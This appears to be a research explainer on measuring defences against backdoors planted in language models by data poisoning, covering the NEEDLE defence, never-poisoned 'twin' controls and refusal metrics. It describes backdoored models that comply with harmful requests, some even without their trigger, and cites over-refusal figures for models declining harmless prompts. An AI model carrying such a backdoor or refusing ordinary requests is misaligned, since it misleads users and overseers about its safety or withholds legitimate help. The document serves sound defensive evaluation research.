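Even so, the effect also appeared without the trigger. With the strongest backdoor of this kind, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 23% of untriggered harmful requests and Gemma-3-12B with 45%, while the other four models complied with 0–13%. The researchers also added each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 prompts. In one backdoored Llama-3.1-8B, half of these tokens had attack success rates of 53% or more, although none was the trigger. The model may have learned to react to almost any token in the trigger's position.

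Accuracy on TruthfulQA also shifted relative to the controls, falling in models with backdoors that suppress refusal and rising by up to 10 points in models with backdoors that change the sentiment of answers. Average accuracy over four benchmarks stayed within about 2.5 points of the controls, so reporting only the average would have hidden these shifts.

These results show that poisoning can have side effects on safety, but they don't explain the insult models. Installing a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers involves training the model on such answers, so it isn't surprising that the effect spreads somewhat to prompts without the trigger. The attacks were also crude. In a post accompanying the paper, Hughes and colleagues write that such methods often damage models too badly for anyone to deploy them. A more careful attacker might leave refusal largely intact, and the backdoored model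 would then be a better reference.

### When a backdoor makes a model look safer

A targeted refusal backdoor can distort the measurement in the opposite direction. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20% of harmful prompts. Someone then adds a backdoor that, even without its trigger, makes the model refuse a quarter of all prompts at random. The harmful-response rate drops to 15%. A defence that removes the backdoor perfectly brings the rate back to 20%, so it appears to make the model less safe by 5 percentage points, although the model's own refusal behaviour hasn't changed.

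Kim and colleagues ran into this problem with the original BackdoorLLM data, which made models give the attacker's refusal to harmful prompts even without the trigger. They kept the 500 poisoned examples and their 500 untriggered counterparts, and added 500 Alpaca examples, 500 harmless requests with helpful answers and 500 harmful requests with safe refusals. They also added a copy of each harmful request with the trigger inserted, paired with the same safe refusal. These copies teach the model that the trigger should change its responses to harmless requests only. The final dataset had 3,000 examples, one sixth of them poisoned.

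This makes it less likely that the backdoor produces the refusals of harmful prompts. But the new data also contains 1,000 examples of safe refusals from the training split of WildGuardMix, the dataset that supplies the safety test. The targeted refusal models may therefore refuse more of the test prompts than the original models did, which would help explain their starting rates of 1.2–6.8%. Some of the rise after NEEDLE could come from losing the effect of this extra training, or refusals that the backdoor still caused, rather than the original model's refusal behaviour.

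### What the average hides

The average fall of 3.74 points for Qwen comes almost entirely from the insult model with the year trigger, whose rate dropped by 28.52 points. Over the other five models, the rate rose by an average of 1.22 points, so the overall average is not good evidence that NEEDLE made the Qwen models slightly safer. The four competing defences also lowered the rate in the insult model, to about 35–37%, so the drop probably has more to do with that model's unusually high starting rate than with anything specific to NEEDLE.

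The 28.52-point drop is good for safety, but a change that large in either direction violates Kim and colleagues' second condition, which requires that untriggered prompts get the same answers as before. The average absolute change was 6.48 points in Qwen and 3.95 in Gemma. By this measure, NEEDLE disturbed the Qwen models more, although Qwen looks better on the signed averages.

A change in percentage points also doesn't show how large the change is relative to the starting rate. In Gemma with the "BadMagic" trigger, harmful answers rose from 51 to 119 in the targeted refusal model and from 356 to about 400 in the insult model. The first increase was only about 3 percentage points larger than the second, but it more than doubled the number of harmful answers.

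### Running the same defence on a never-poisoned twin

A defence can damage even a model that has no backdoor. To measure this damage, *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) applies the same defence to a never-poisoned twin, a model trained in the same way but with the original examples in place of the poisoned ones. The damage to the twin is the tare, named after the weight of an empty container, which one subtracts from the total to find the weight of the contents.

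The comparison involves four measurements. For example, the figures below are average accuracies over 11 training runs from when Xu and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers to remove a BadNets backdoor. The accuracies after the defence are calculated from the reported losses.

| Model | Before defence | After defence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 91.64% | 90.63% | 1.01 points |
| Never-poisoned twin | 93.71% | 93.58% | 0.13 points |

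A conventional report would give only the poisoned model's loss of 1.01 points. The unpoisoned twin lost 0.13 points, so the other 0.88 appeared only in the poisoned model. After the defence, the two models were almost 3 points apart, but the poisoning had caused about 2 points of that gap before the defence.

The results differed for other defences. SAU, for example, lowered the poisoned model's score by 1.39 points but its twin's by 2.70, so the conventional figure understated the damage to a healthy model. Of the eight defences tested on this backdoor, one ruined the twin, and the other seven lowered its score by 0.13 to 5.70 points.

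The starting model can even determine whether a defence appears to raise or lower accuracy. For the WaNet attack, a widely used benchmark stopped training before the planned reduction in the learning rate, which left the models undertrained. Three defences that include further training then raised the twin's accuracy by an average of 1.84 points. When Xu and colleagues changed only the learning-rate schedule, the same defences lowered it by 0.78 points. In the BadNets models, the opposite change of schedule turned a loss of 0.50 points into a gain of 2.08. Fine-tuning tended to bring low-scoring models up to a similar accuracy, so its apparent effect depended largely on their starting accuracy.

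In Gemma, clean fine-tuning similarly brought the very different harmful-response rates of four models close together. Its average effect over all six attacks, a rise of 1.44 points, therefore depends heavily on which backdoored models the researchers included. Comparing several defences on the same backdoored model avoids this problem, because they all start from the same harmful-response rate.

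Xu and colleagues do not subtract the twin's safety loss from the poisoned model's to estimate how much safety is lost by removing the backdoor. If the two models start at different levels of safety, that gap may account for part of any difference in their losses, and the four measurements can't separate its effect from that of removing the backdoor.

According to Xu and colleagues, *SoK* (2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, recommends testing a defence on a clean model. Bouger and colleagues ran a related control by training their backdoored models on text without triggers, but this doesn't show how a defence affects a clean model.

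The main evidence in *TARE* is about the accuracy of image classifiers, not refusal. Xu and colleagues also ran an exploratory test of two defences on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but they used settings too harsh for practical use and base no claims on the results. Accuracy on MMLU fell by 11.5 points, compared with about 10.1 points in the twins.

### What a twin for refusal would require

For the insult backdoor, a twin would start from the same original model and train on the same prompts in the same order, but without triggers or insults. Its harmful-response rate before any defence would show how much ordinary fine-tuning had weakened refusal, and the difference between its rate and the backdoored model's would show what the poisoning had added. Testing the original model too would show how far the final model's rate is from that of the model the developer released.

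A defence should also be tested on the twin because results from the backdoored model alone can hide a loss of safety. Suppose a defence lowers the backdoored model's harmful-response rate from 57% to 35% but raises the twin's rate from 25% to 30%. The backdoored model improves by 22 points, but the same defence makes a healthy model 5 points worse. The repaired model is also still less safe than the twin was before the defence was applied.

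Clean fine-tuning and overwriting would work on a twin without changes, but NEEDLE would not, because it needs a backdoor direction. Adding "BadMagic" to a prompt should barely change the twin's activations, but NEEDLE would still scale the small difference up to a unit vector and remove it, so it could remove an almost arbitrary direction. That would measure the harm from mistakenly treating a model that has no backdoor. A researcher could instead remove the backdoored model's direction from the twin, to measure the harm from losing that particular direction.

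Xu and colleagues faced a similar choice with Neural Cleanse, which repairs a model only if it detects a trigger. It leaves the twin unchanged when it detects none, but forcing the repair lowered the twin's score by 3.40 points. Researchers studying refusal would need to state whether they repaired the twin only if a trigger was detected or forced the repair.

The measurement would also need to check that the defence had worked. When calculating how much poisoning adds to the loss of safety, Xu and colleagues count only models whose attack success is at most 5% after the defence. Three of the 12 models edited with NEEDLE would fail this test, and all three had targeted refusal backdoors. Xu and colleagues also require a model to keep most of its ability, because a ruined model also stops giving the attacker's response.

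Finally, each twin and each backdoored model would need several training runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that a small Llama model fine-tuned on the Dolly dataset could score 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness, depending only on the random seed. That 9-point difference is about as large as the biggest rise in the NEEDLE tests, where each result comes from one backdoored model.

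### Why one safety score isn't enough

Three rates describe different parts of refusal behaviour. The harmful-response rate is the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer, and the refusal rate is the share of harmful prompts that the model declines. The two needn't add up to 100%, since a model can also give a safe answer without refusing, or write nonsense. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that the model declines. In this hypothetical example, three edits produce the same harmful-response rate:

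| Model | Harmful-response rate | Refusal rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 20% | 75% | 5% |
| Edit that damages the model's writing | 10% | 40% | 5% |
| Edit that makes the model refuse too readily | 10% | 88% | 40% |
| Edit that improves refusal | 10% | 85% | 5% |

All three edits look equally good on the harmful-response rate alone. The refusal rate is needed to identify the damaged model, and the over-refusal rate to identify the one that refuses too readily.

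*LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about crime in the United States, gives an example of the first check. Gemma-2B's low harmfulness scores came mainly from refusals rather than from being too weak to give detailed answers. It refused 62.9–92.4% of requests, depending on the type of attack, and gave detailed instructions when an attack succeeded. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) likewise recommends reading harmfulness scores alongside refusal rates, because its scale puts refusals in the least harmful category.

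Over-refusal needs its own test because the other rates don't predict it. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and harmful compliance across 21 models. One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless requests but complied with 11.7% of harmful ones.

Measured over-refusal also depends on the choice of harmless prompts. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) compared defences on two sets of safe prompts and found consistently more over-refusal on XSTest, whose prompts look dangerous, than on prompts from Open Assistant. It also counted partial refusals, which a yes-or-no label can miss.

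After editing, the targeted refusal models in the NEEDLE tests used refusal phrases on untriggered everyday prompts no more often than before. This is good evidence that they still answer ordinary requests, but it doesn't cover harmless requests that look dangerous, like those in XSTest and the larger OR-Bench. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out that such benchmarks mostly test each prompt separately, so they can miss cases where a small change of wording turns an answer into a refusal. Testing several paraphrases of each request before and after an edit would show whether the edit made refusal less consistent.
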